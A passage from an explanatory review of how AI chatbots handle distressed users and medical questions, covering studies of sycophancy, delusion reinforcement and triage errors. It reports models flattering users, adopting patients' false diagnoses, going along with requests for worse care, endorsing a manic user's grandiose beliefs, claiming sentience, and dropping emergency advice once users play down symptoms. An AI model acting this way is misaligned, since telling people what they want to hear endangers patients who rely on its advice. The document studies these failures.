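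Prompts also affect some models far more than others. When Shi and colleagues used the warmth instructions from the *Nature* study instead of a plain prompt, GPT-4o mini's MedQA score fell from 75.6% to 73.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 55.0% to 42.6%. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports a similar spread among 13 small models prompted to have agreeable or disagreeable personalities. An agreeable personality made some of them much more sycophantic but had little effect on others.

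### When a patient argues with the model

Even without warmth training, a model can give in to a patient who is wrong. Researchers call this medical sycophancy and usually measure it by having a second AI model play a patient who repeatedly pressures the first.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency patients who wanted opioids for a recent backache, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a migraine-like headache, none of which they needed. Nineteen models available in October 2025 played the doctor, with instructions that included the relevant guidelines and told them to be empathetic. Each patient kept asking over ten exchanges, using one of five tactics. Some expressed fear ("What if it's a brain tumor?"), while others cited studies, quoted friends' experiences, challenged the doctor's judgement or acted as if the matter were already settled.

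Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never did. Fear worked in 36.1% of conversations, and the success rates of all five tactics fell between 35.1% and 39.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But fear's success depended on the request, with rates of 50.5% in conversations about CT scans and 22.1% in those about opioids.

A frightened user therefore seems to run about the same risk as any other insistent user, and the choice of model matters much more. But Peng and colleagues compared frightened patients only with patients who were insistent in other ways, not with calm ones, so we can't tell how much the fear added to the risk.

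In these scenarios, giving in led to too much care, but it can also lead to too little. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the *New York Times*. According to the paper, an AI model convinced Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He didn't have the complication, but he refused treatment until it was too late and died of the cancer.

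Manoranjan and colleagues tested how easily a patient's false belief can change a model's diagnosis. They gave nine models 1,391 medical cases written in the first person and asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The simulated patient then insisted on a diagnosis three times without adding any symptoms. Some of the false diagnoses were close to the right one, some were unrelated, and some were diseases the researchers had made up.

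On average, the models adopted the patient's false diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one. Two models that consumers can use for free did better with these close alternatives, but Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted them in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, while Gemma-3-27B accepted invented diseases half the time.

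Two of the simulated patients resembled distressed users. One was anxious and had been reading about illnesses online, and the other feared a serious diagnosis and argued for a more acceptable one. Neither was especially persuasive. Models adopted their beliefs, and those of a patient who quoted another AI, at average rates between 12.6% and 21.9%, compared with 43.0% for a patient who claimed to have a rare disease and to have long been dismissed by doctors.

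More worryingly, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations in which the patient mildly disagreed without suggesting an alternative. An anxious person who keeps saying "I'm not sure that's right" may therefore get a different answer without giving any new medical information. Some of those changes would have corrected a mistake, but on the MedQA cases, pressure from a false belief lowered every model's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 percentage points.

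### When the user wants a particular kind of care

Users often have a preference about what to do as well as a belief about what is wrong. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated caregivers who asked about a child, an elderly parent or an animal. The researchers wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference works. In some conversations the caregiver asked neutral questions, and in others they wanted a worse option. Among the cases where a model first gave appropriate advice, the researchers counted how often the advice became inappropriate within five exchanges.

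A stated preference for worse care raised this rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The rate rose from 3.9% in neutral conversations to 33.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 19.3% to 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Much of the change came early, with Claude Sonnet 5's rate rising from 7.1% after its first reply to 42.0% after one follow-up. An automatic judge rated at least 78% of the failures as capable of causing moderate or severe harm.

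The caregiver's manner had much less effect. Mishra and colleagues tested five personalities, including one that expressed fear, guilt or distress. When the caregiver stated no preference for worse care, these personalities raised the rate by an average of 2.0 to 6.9 points. A distressed user who says only "I'm terrified" may therefore be at less risk than one who also says "I don't want to take her in."

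Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of the conversations about children and elderly parents. In the part of the sample that allowed a direct comparison, a preference for worse care raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to the trainees, and by 46.7 points according to the automatic judge. The trainees confirmed that the models gave way more often, but the automatic judge's figure may be too high.

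A model that resists false claims may still give in to a parent's wishes. Claude Sonnet 5 was the least sycophantic model in the diagnosis study but among the worst in the caregiver study, and the difference between the tasks may explain why. A model ranking diagnoses has to decide what is true, whereas a model advising a caregiver has to recommend or permit a course of action, so it can keep its medical objections and still go along with the request. In one conversation about a baby who was spitting up, Claude Sonnet 5 offered unnecessary acid-reducing medicine while still objecting to it on clinical grounds.

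### What distress adds by itself

Researchers disagree about whether an emotional message makes the answer worse when the user states no false belief or preference. In the *Nature* experiment, sadness widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original models. In *MedRoundsQA*, the patient's emotional state had a modest effect on diagnosis, and the effect varied between models. A poor command of the language impaired diagnosis more.

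Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after 1,664 questions. They tested two small models, each in its original form and after two kinds of retraining. Accuracy on a test of medical reasoning fell in five of the six versions. The original Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering the medical question. Desperate messages caused its largest losses. On a separate test of sycophancy, however, emotion made the models slightly less likely to agree with the user.

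These results suggest that distress can cause a model to fail in two ways. It may agree with a sad user's mistake, or it may respond to the distress and neglect the medical question. Measuring only one could make the model look safer than it is. The danger is clearest when a message combines strong feeling with the answer the user hopes for, as when the man with the tight chest writes that he is probably just anxious.

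### Giving the model a trusted source

One possible remedy is grounding, which means giving the model a reliable text to base its answer on. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık et al., 2026) tested this with 500 consumer health questions, five openly available models and 1.2 million trials. In each trial, the user made a false medical claim, either in the first message or after the model had given a correct answer. In half of the conditions, the system prompt contained the verified answer.

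Grounding reduced agreement with false claims in the user's first message from 3.73% to 1.34%, or by almost two-thirds. When the user pushed back with a false claim after a correct answer, grounding reduced agreement only from 7.80% to 6.30%, or by about a fifth. Some models abandoned the correct answer even though it was still in their context.

Ping and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of two models in the grounded trials. After a challenge, the models gave in about 77% of the time when more than 40% of the sentences in their reasoning re-examined their earlier answer, and less than 2% of the time when few sentences did. This is only a correlation, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But the pattern fits the finding that doubt alone can change a diagnosis.

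The overall rates are much lower than in the diagnosis study, probably because the questions were easier to settle and the user challenged the model only once. Ping and colleagues did not vary the user's emotions, so their work doesn't show whether grounding helps more or less when someone is upset. The test was also easier than real use, where a product would first have to find the right source. Grounding still seems worth using for a first answer, but a frightened user who keeps questioning that answer needs more protection than grounding provides.

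### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work. Shi and colleagues offer some encouragement. They trained small models on 4,803 examples that matched the kinds of question in their tests. Every reply was warm in one version, while the other used a professional tone for medicine, a firm one for correcting mistakes and a warm one for emotional support.

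Neither version changed scores on the two medical tests by more than 6 percentage points, though there were more small losses than gains. The warm version did at least as well on MedQA as the one with varied tones. The training examples came from many of the same collections as the test questions, which may make the method look better than it would in ordinary use. Models trained with varied tones also remained highly sycophantic. Llama-3.1-8B resisted the user's opinion in only 9.6% of test questions, up from 3.7%.

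When Shi and colleagues rewarded mainly empathy in a preliminary trial with one small model, the model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts. A developer who wants both warmth and accuracy will probably have to score both, as the work on scoring rules in *From Preference Data to Personalization* also suggests.

The best evidence from current models is about prompts rather than training. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in simulated conversations with five user messages each. They scored sycophancy separately from coldness, which included ignoring or misrepresenting what the user had shared. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the relevant conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Both were rarely cold.

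The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy fell to 3.1%, but its coldness rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy fell to 7.4%, but its coldness rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Claude Fable 5.1's coldness also rose, from 1.8% to 12.8%. A frightened person might stop reading a cold answer before the end, even if it is right.

Pulipaka and colleagues used a third prompt to instruct four models to be accurate, proportionately warm and attentive to what the user had disclosed. Sycophancy fell to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and no model was cold in more than 2 of the 110 conversations that tested for coldness. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers had adjusted this prompt by hand to do well on their scoring rules and only some of the conversations concerned health.

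Current models can therefore be kind without agreeing so readily, at least when their instructions ask for both. It is less certain whether training can make them do this reliably in medical conversations, because the researchers who retrained models for warmth used small or older ones, and those who tested current models did not retrain them.

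## How comfort can reinforce the problem

A warm reply can do harm even without the factual errors that warmth sometimes causes. It may relieve a fear in a way that makes it return, strengthen a delusion, or make it easier to put off treatment. Worried relatives make the same mistakes, but they get tired or start to have doubts, while an agent can keep replying all night.

### Validating a feeling and endorsing a belief

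A feeling can make sense even when the belief behind it is false. If a woman thinks her neighbours are poisoning her, an agent can tell her that her fear makes sense without agreeing that they are. But telling her she was right to trust her instincts also endorses the belief.

Many replies comfort the user and reinforce the problem at the same time. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. The chatbot called the user's feelings justified and added that the colleague had been disrespectful, though it had only the user's account. The user later decided that they had read too much into the situation and that the advice would have escalated an imaginary quarrel.

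A chatbot can also endorse a belief by repeating it without question. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues) describes a simulated client who felt that she was a burden and that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot acknowledged "a very significant pain" and said this was a heavy burden to bear. The psychologists who reviewed the session thought the reply had made things worse by supporting the belief.

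A therapist might well begin the same way, but would then ask what her father had actually done and what else it might mean. This is Socratic questioning, a standard technique in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine the thoughts behind their distress. The questions let the client test the belief herself instead of taking someone else's word for it.

### Reassurance that brings the fear back

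Suppose the woman who begged an AI agent to tell her that her breast lump was nothing then has a scan, and it shows a harmless cyst. That night she asks the agent whether scans miss cancers. It answers, correctly, that they sometimes do but that a simple cyst is usually easy to recognise, and adds that she can feel relieved. She feels relieved for an hour, then wonders whether hers was really a simple cyst and asks again.

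The relief rewards her for asking, so she is more likely to ask again. She also never finds out that the fear would have faded without an answer. Each reply may give her something new to worry about, such as the word "usually". By the tenth question she is checking rather than looking for information, like someone who keeps going back to see whether the stove is off. A friend would eventually point out that she had already asked, but an agent that doesn't remember the earlier questions answers as if she were asking for the first time.

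A therapist would make sure that the woman with the cyst had received a proper medical answer once, and would then stop repeating it. This follows the logic of exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which a person faces the feared situation without performing the ritual that brings relief. Iftikhar and colleagues give the example of a therapist who prevents a compulsive hand-washer from washing. The woman might agree not to ask her question for an hour, and later for a whole evening, to learn that she can bear some uncertainty. A new lump or a change in the skin would still need a medical answer, however anxious she was.

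A therapist who declines to reassure her may sound colder than the agent, and she might rate the agent's reply as more helpful. The claim that chatbots feed this cycle is plausible, but it rests mainly on what therapists know about anxiety, not on studies of chatbot users, so the size of the risk is unknown. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* warns that chatbots may become sources of reassurance, but it calls the wider evidence preliminary.

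### Agreement that strengthens a delusion

A delusion is a fixed belief held despite evidence against it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the following week, he talked intensively with ChatGPT-4o. He slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

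The man later gave his doctors the transcript. The chatbot had advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it explained that people with mania usually lose insight, then praised him for "checking in, wanting care". The general statement about mania was reasonable, but the chatbot used it to suggest to a man in a manic episode that he wasn't having one.

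The transcript shows how a chatbot's agreement can reinforce a person's beliefs. He offered an idea, and the chatbot made it grander and more coherent. When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that others could mistake his awakening for illness, which gave him a reason to discount their concern. After recovering, he wrote that he had started to ignore advice from family, friends and doctors. In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and cited the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him for assessment, and his care plan ruled out using ChatGPT. He also reported that a different language model, given the same prompt, had suggested seeing a doctor.

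A therapist would acknowledge the person's fear or excitement without agreeing with the delusion or trying to win an argument about it. The therapist would then ask when the experiences began, what else could explain them, and whether the person was sleeping or in danger. Agreeing removes a check against reality, while attacking the belief directly may lead the person to defend it or stop talking.

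OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges that the user is scared, says that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. Many therapists would contradict the belief less bluntly at first, but the reply acknowledges the user's fear without confirming the belief.

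### Sympathy that supports avoidance

Avoiding something frightening brings relief, and the relief makes further avoidance more likely. Suppose a man with blood in his stool has cancelled two colonoscopies. He tells an AI agent that he can't face a third appointment. The agent says he has been through a lot and can wait until he feels ready. The reply contains no false medical claim. But he may never feel ready, and if he has cancer, it could grow while he waits.

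A therapist would say that the dread made sense but keep discussing the appointment. They would ask whether he feared pain, embarrassment or the result, because each needs different help. He could ask the clinic about sedation if he feared pain, or talk to a nurse beforehand if he was embarrassed. The therapist might then encourage him to ring the clinic during the session. People often become less afraid by doing the thing they fear, so waiting for the fear to pass can prolong it.

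*Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example. A user says that repeated exhaustion makes them feel like "just a useless person". The reply gently agrees that the user might be "limited" and advises them to avoid anything that would keep confirming it. The reply sounds sympathetic about the exhaustion, but it accepts the user's harsh label and recommends withdrawing.

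### Scoring the direction of a reply

Han and colleagues call this implicit sycophancy, where a reply sounds empathetic but reinforces a harmful way of thinking. To test whether a program could detect it, they paired each of 500 user contexts with three replies. One subtly reinforced the user's distorted belief, another only acknowledged the distress, and the third was also empathetic but encouraged the user to question the belief or take action. The researchers matched the replies for length and supportive language so that the program could not identify the harmful one by its tone.

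Their method estimates the user's state before and after each reply. A language model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, reads the text and estimates how unpleasant the user's mood is, how agitated they are, and how strongly they show each of ten distorted patterns of thought, such as expecting catastrophe. The method then calculates severity as

0.45 × unpleasantness + 0.20 × agitation + 0.35 × high-risk distortions

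with each quantity running from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user starts with scores of 0.6 for unpleasantness, 0.5 for agitation and 0.3 for distortions, which give a severity of 0.475. Two possible replies soothe the user equally, lowering unpleasantness to 0.5 and agitation to 0.2. The first endorses the user's belief and raises distortions to 0.7, so severity rises to 0.51 even though the user is calmer. The second questions the belief and lowers distortions to 0.2, so severity falls to 0.335.

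In a further measure, the penalty for deterioration grows exponentially with severity, while the credit for recovery is capped. A simple statistical model combines this measure with the estimated states and the changes between them to classify the reply as harmful or not.

Han and colleagues measure accuracy with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to performance on harmful and harmless replies. Their method scored 0.65 on previously unseen replies, and a program that compared the meaning of the texts scored 0.60. A language model using a written scoring guide scored 0.35, which is lower than the 0.40 a program would have scored by calling every reply harmless, since a third of the replies were harmful. Developers who rely on a language model to check whether replies are supportive could therefore miss this kind of harm.

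The method is far from a reliable detector, though. Removing the measure that separates deterioration from recovery barely changed the score. On a small test in a different format, a language model judging the text directly did better than the method. The researchers also wrote the benchmark around their own definitions of harmful and productive replies. The "after" state is an estimate from text, and nobody observed whether a real person got better or worse.

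### Judging chatbots by a therapist's code of ethics

Iftikhar and colleagues, most of them at Brown University, asked whether chatbots instructed to act as CBT counsellors would meet the professional standards for therapists. Over 18 months, seven peer counsellors with CBT training wrote such instructions and tested them in 110 sessions, with themselves as the clients. They met regularly in focus groups to discuss what went wrong. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

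The researchers also produced 27 simulated sessions from public transcripts of human counselling. They gave a chatbot the conversation up to a client's message and had it write the counsellor's next reply. Three licensed clinical psychologists, who had not helped design the instructions, independently reviewed these sessions. The team then combined the reviews with the peer counsellors' observations, compared the problems with codes such as the American Psychological Association's, and identified 15 risks under five themes.

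| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the user's experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Lecturing; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming users for their distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
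| Lack of safety and crisis management | Leaving users to spot errors; mishandling crises; working beyond its competence; abandoning the user |

The practitioners objected to simulated empathy because a chatbot has not had the experiences its words imply. When a therapist mentions their own sleepless nights, the client learns something true about another person. A chatbot that writes "Oh, dear friend. I see you" may lead a lonely user to believe in a relationship that doesn't exist. A user who knows they are talking to a machine might find the phrase comforting without being deceived. The study did not test the phrase's effect on clients.

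This is good evidence that the problems occur and that instructions to follow CBT don't prevent them. It can't show how often they occur, or whether chatbots breach the standards more than human counsellors do, because human replies did not go through the same review. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), Iftikhar accepts that human therapists can make the same mistakes, but points out that professional boards can hold them to account.

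### Whether chatbots cause delusions

The news media often use the term "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation* notes that it is not an established diagnosis and that current evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. If so, a reply that is harmless to one person could be dangerous to another.

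Case reports can show what the chatbot wrote and when, but they rarely isolate its effect. Shah and Morrin think drug use more likely caused their patient's illness, and lack of sleep may also have contributed. His transcript is stronger evidence that the chatbot interfered with treatment than that it caused the illness, since he cited its advice when he refused the medicine. However, he later stopped olanzapine again during a voluntary admission and recovered.

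*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions and hallucinations whose parents found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot. Its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she reached hospital, but she also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so doctors had to look for a physical illness. Mental illness can also increase chatbot use, because someone who is becoming manic may talk more to everyone.

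*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), the largest transcript study, analysed 391,562 messages from only 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o. The researchers had a language model label the messages for 28 features they had defined, then checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time.

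The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. The paper gives the overall share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

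These figures come from conversations that went badly. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of untroubled users, so ordinary chats might contain much of the same sycophancy. The link between romantic messages and longer conversations is a correlation. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached may send more of them.

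*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models how sycophancy could lead even a perfectly rational user to become confident in a false belief. To illustrate part of the idea, suppose a man gives his theory a 10% chance of being true and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each agreement should then double his odds. If he treats five agreements as independent, his confidence rises from 10% to 78%. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, he has learned nothing about the theory. The paper's mathematical model can show that a cause is possible, but not whether real people reason this way.

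The only estimate for a very large group of users comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is roughly 560,000 people, according to Shah and Morrin. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate might change significantly.

Because these signs are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimate. If 500 in every million users truly show them, a detector might find 400 of those users but wrongly flag 3 in every 10,000 of the others, or about 300 people. It would then flag 0.07% of all users, and more than two in five of those flagged would be false alarms. The estimate also doesn't show how many people were ill before they used ChatGPT, or how many would have become ill without it.

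OpenAI reports that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, though the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the company's mental health tests. To find out whether chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to follow similar people with different levels or kinds of chatbot use, starting before anyone became ill.

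### Evidence that chatbots help

Some chatbots do seem to reduce symptoms. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built for therapy, among US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Users improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. Random assignment makes this much better evidence about cause than a case report. But a comparison with a waiting list can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot's therapy rather than from attention or expecting to improve.

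*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* also reports that Woebot and Wysa, two other purpose-built tools, may help with depression and anxiety. In *From Tool to Agent*, Ma, Chen and Yang (2026) reviewed 61 studies of AI in mental health and found that newer conversational agents might reduce symptoms in controlled settings. They rated only about a quarter of the studies as high quality and concluded that these agents could not replace even standard low-intensity care.

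Many users of general chatbots say they benefit too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* accepts that many of these benefits are real but warns that a minority of users drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks. But comfort alone is weak evidence of improvement. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that users found ELIZA comforting, although this early chatbot mostly picked out keywords and turned them into questions.

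The trial results and the case reports can both be accurate. A purpose-built tool may help most people with depression or anxiety, while a general chatbot may harm a few people who are becoming psychotic. Trials of ordinary size would probably miss such rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 200 users would have about an 18% chance of including even one case.

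## How agents misjudge the urgency of a medical problem

An agent can under-triage a medical problem by recommending less urgent care than it requires, or over-triage it by recommending more. Under-triage is usually the worse mistake, and a soothing reply makes it harder to notice. In February 2026, researchers reported that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged about half of the emergencies in their main test. Others then argued that the test's format had produced much of that result.

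### Why the two errors have unequal costs

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 men who describe a tight chest like the 58-year-old's are having a heart attack. An agent that tells all 1,000 to rest is right 95% of the time, but it leaves 50 men at home in danger. An agent that tells them all to call an ambulance is much safer because it gets those 50 to hospital, although it sends the other 950 on a needless trip.

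If p is the chance of an emergency, M the harm of missing one and N the cost of a needless trip, sending the person to hospital is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × N

which is true whenever p is greater than N / (M + N). If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as a wasted trip, the agent should send anyone whose chance of having one is above 1%. A triage system's overall accuracy therefore says little about its safety unless we also know which way it errs.

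The two errors also differ in how soon anyone discovers them. Hospital staff can usually tell within hours that a patient didn't need to come. But a patient whom an agent has wrongly reassured has less reason to call anyone, so the mistake may stay hidden until he gets worse. Over-triage still does harm, and *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) points out that it adds to the demand on emergency departments, where crowding delays care for others. A user who has had several false alarms may also ignore the next warning.

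### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the best-known test of a consumer product. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), it was the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. The researchers, most of them at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, used the product's website from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after its launch. The product ran on GPT-5 mini at the time.

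The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to assign each of the 60 cases to one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Half the cases had a single correct level, and the other half were borderline, with two neighbouring levels the physicians considered reasonable.

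The researchers then varied four details of each case: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Each detail had two options, which gave 16 conditions per case and 960 replies in all. In every message, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to explain its answer, choose one level by letter and state its confidence.

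In the cases with a single correct level, the product did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0% of replies when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and in 76.9% when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended too much care, usually by one level, in 83 of 128 replies (64.8%) about problems that patients could monitor at home, but it never sent these patients to an emergency department. In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (51.6%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

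Those 64 replies concerned only two medical problems, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Of the 33 under-triaged replies, 28 were about asthma and 5 were about ketoacidosis, out of 32 replies on each. In a separate check of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the product did not under-triage any of them in 128 replies.

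Adding those replies to the total would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose, and neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its real users.

The researchers found no significant difference by race or sex, but there were too few under-triaged replies to rule one out.

### Warning signs named and then dismissed

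The asthma patient was 36 and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one version of the case, a blood test also showed slightly raised carbon dioxide. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and clear more carbon dioxide than normal, so a raised level can mean they are tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately.

ChatGPT Health identified the problem, calling the test result "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and noted that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". With the test results, 13 of 16 replies told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department, compared with 15 of 16 without them.

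These explanations treat the absence of the worst signs as evidence that the patient can wait. But urgency also depends on how the illness is likely to progress, and a man who can still talk may not be able to in two hours. The ketoacidosis replies had the same weakness. ChatGPT Health identified the condition but called it "early" or "mild", and some of its replies described normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

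All five replies that under-triaged ketoacidosis came from the version with test results. Test results made the product more accurate overall, mostly because they stopped it from sending people with minor illnesses to a doctor. In emergencies, under-triage was more common with test results (56.2%) than without (46.9%), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Normal results may make a model more likely to reassure someone who is seriously ill.

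Other chatbots have underestimated the urgency of some psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly in March 2026. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often acknowledged that the person was deteriorating badly but justified the delay by citing the absence of suicidal intent, violence or another classic danger sign. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases.

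That rate is much lower than ChatGPT Health's, and 97.1% of all the errors were overestimates of urgency. However, each message contained every fact needed to judge the case, which a distressed person's message rarely would.

### When someone says it is nothing serious

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an opinion someone has already offered. Half of the messages included a comment from another person, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 replies (3.3%) without such a comment and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Of the eight effects the researchers had planned to test, only this one was significant.

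The paper's summary attributes this to family or friends playing down symptoms, but some comments raised a false alarm instead. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and comments had no significant effect in cases with a single correct level. The results show that other people's opinions can influence the product's advice, but are weak evidence that reassurance makes it miss emergencies.

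Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis case without test results. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants that included no comment from another person, but in only one of the eight that did. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. Anchoring can therefore affect how at least some models judge a clear emergency.

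Users may also play down their own symptoms, as the man with the tight chest did. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users of three WhatsApp health chatbots from India, South Africa and Kenya. The chatbots were run on ChatGPT or Claude and on MedGemma, a model trained for medicine. In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the chatbot correctly told her to get emergency care. She then wrote that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replied that this "can be normal" and dropped its advice, although she had given it no good reason to.

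The Kenyan chatbot initially maintained its emergency advice in only 2 of 9 scenarios in which the user played down the symptoms. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all 9. Some faults were in the software around the model. For instance, a polite "thanks" could end the session during an unresolved emergency. The lead authors work for UserTrace, a company that evaluates chatbots, so they have an interest in showing that such testing works. But the transcripts show the chatbot giving correct advice and then withdrawing it.

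### The suicide banner that disappeared

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with a 27-year-old patient who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought of a method and wanted help. The banner appeared with all 16 replies when the message described only his symptoms, but with none when the researchers added normal blood test results.

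Normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person safe, but when the patient's results were normal, ChatGPT Health did not give him the direct link to a helpline that it otherwise provided. He might have needed that link that night. The written advice did not change in this way, as all 32 replies recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, one of the two levels of urgency the physicians accepted.

The researchers then added five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, for a total of 14 cases and 224 replies. The banner appeared in 4 of the 14 cases and in none of the 160 replies to the other ten. In three of the scenarios, the person had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. Only one of the six cases based on these scenarios produced the banner, which appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method.

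These results come from a small set of cases, since the 16 variants of each case differ only in details such as race and sex. The researchers did not establish what triggers the banner, though the blood tests may have made the message look like a request to interpret results. Users can't rely on a warning that disappears when they add irrelevant information. The test covered only single messages, and a suicidal crisis that develops over a long conversation may be even harder to detect.

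### Whether the exam format produced the failures

An OpenAI spokesperson objected in Riddle's (2026) *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that the study did not reflect real use. DHInsights reports a fuller version of the objection, that the product is meant for conversations where users add context by answering follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the product would be unlikely to do better with real users, because they would leave out facts that the written cases included. An agent can recover those facts in conversation only if it asks for them.

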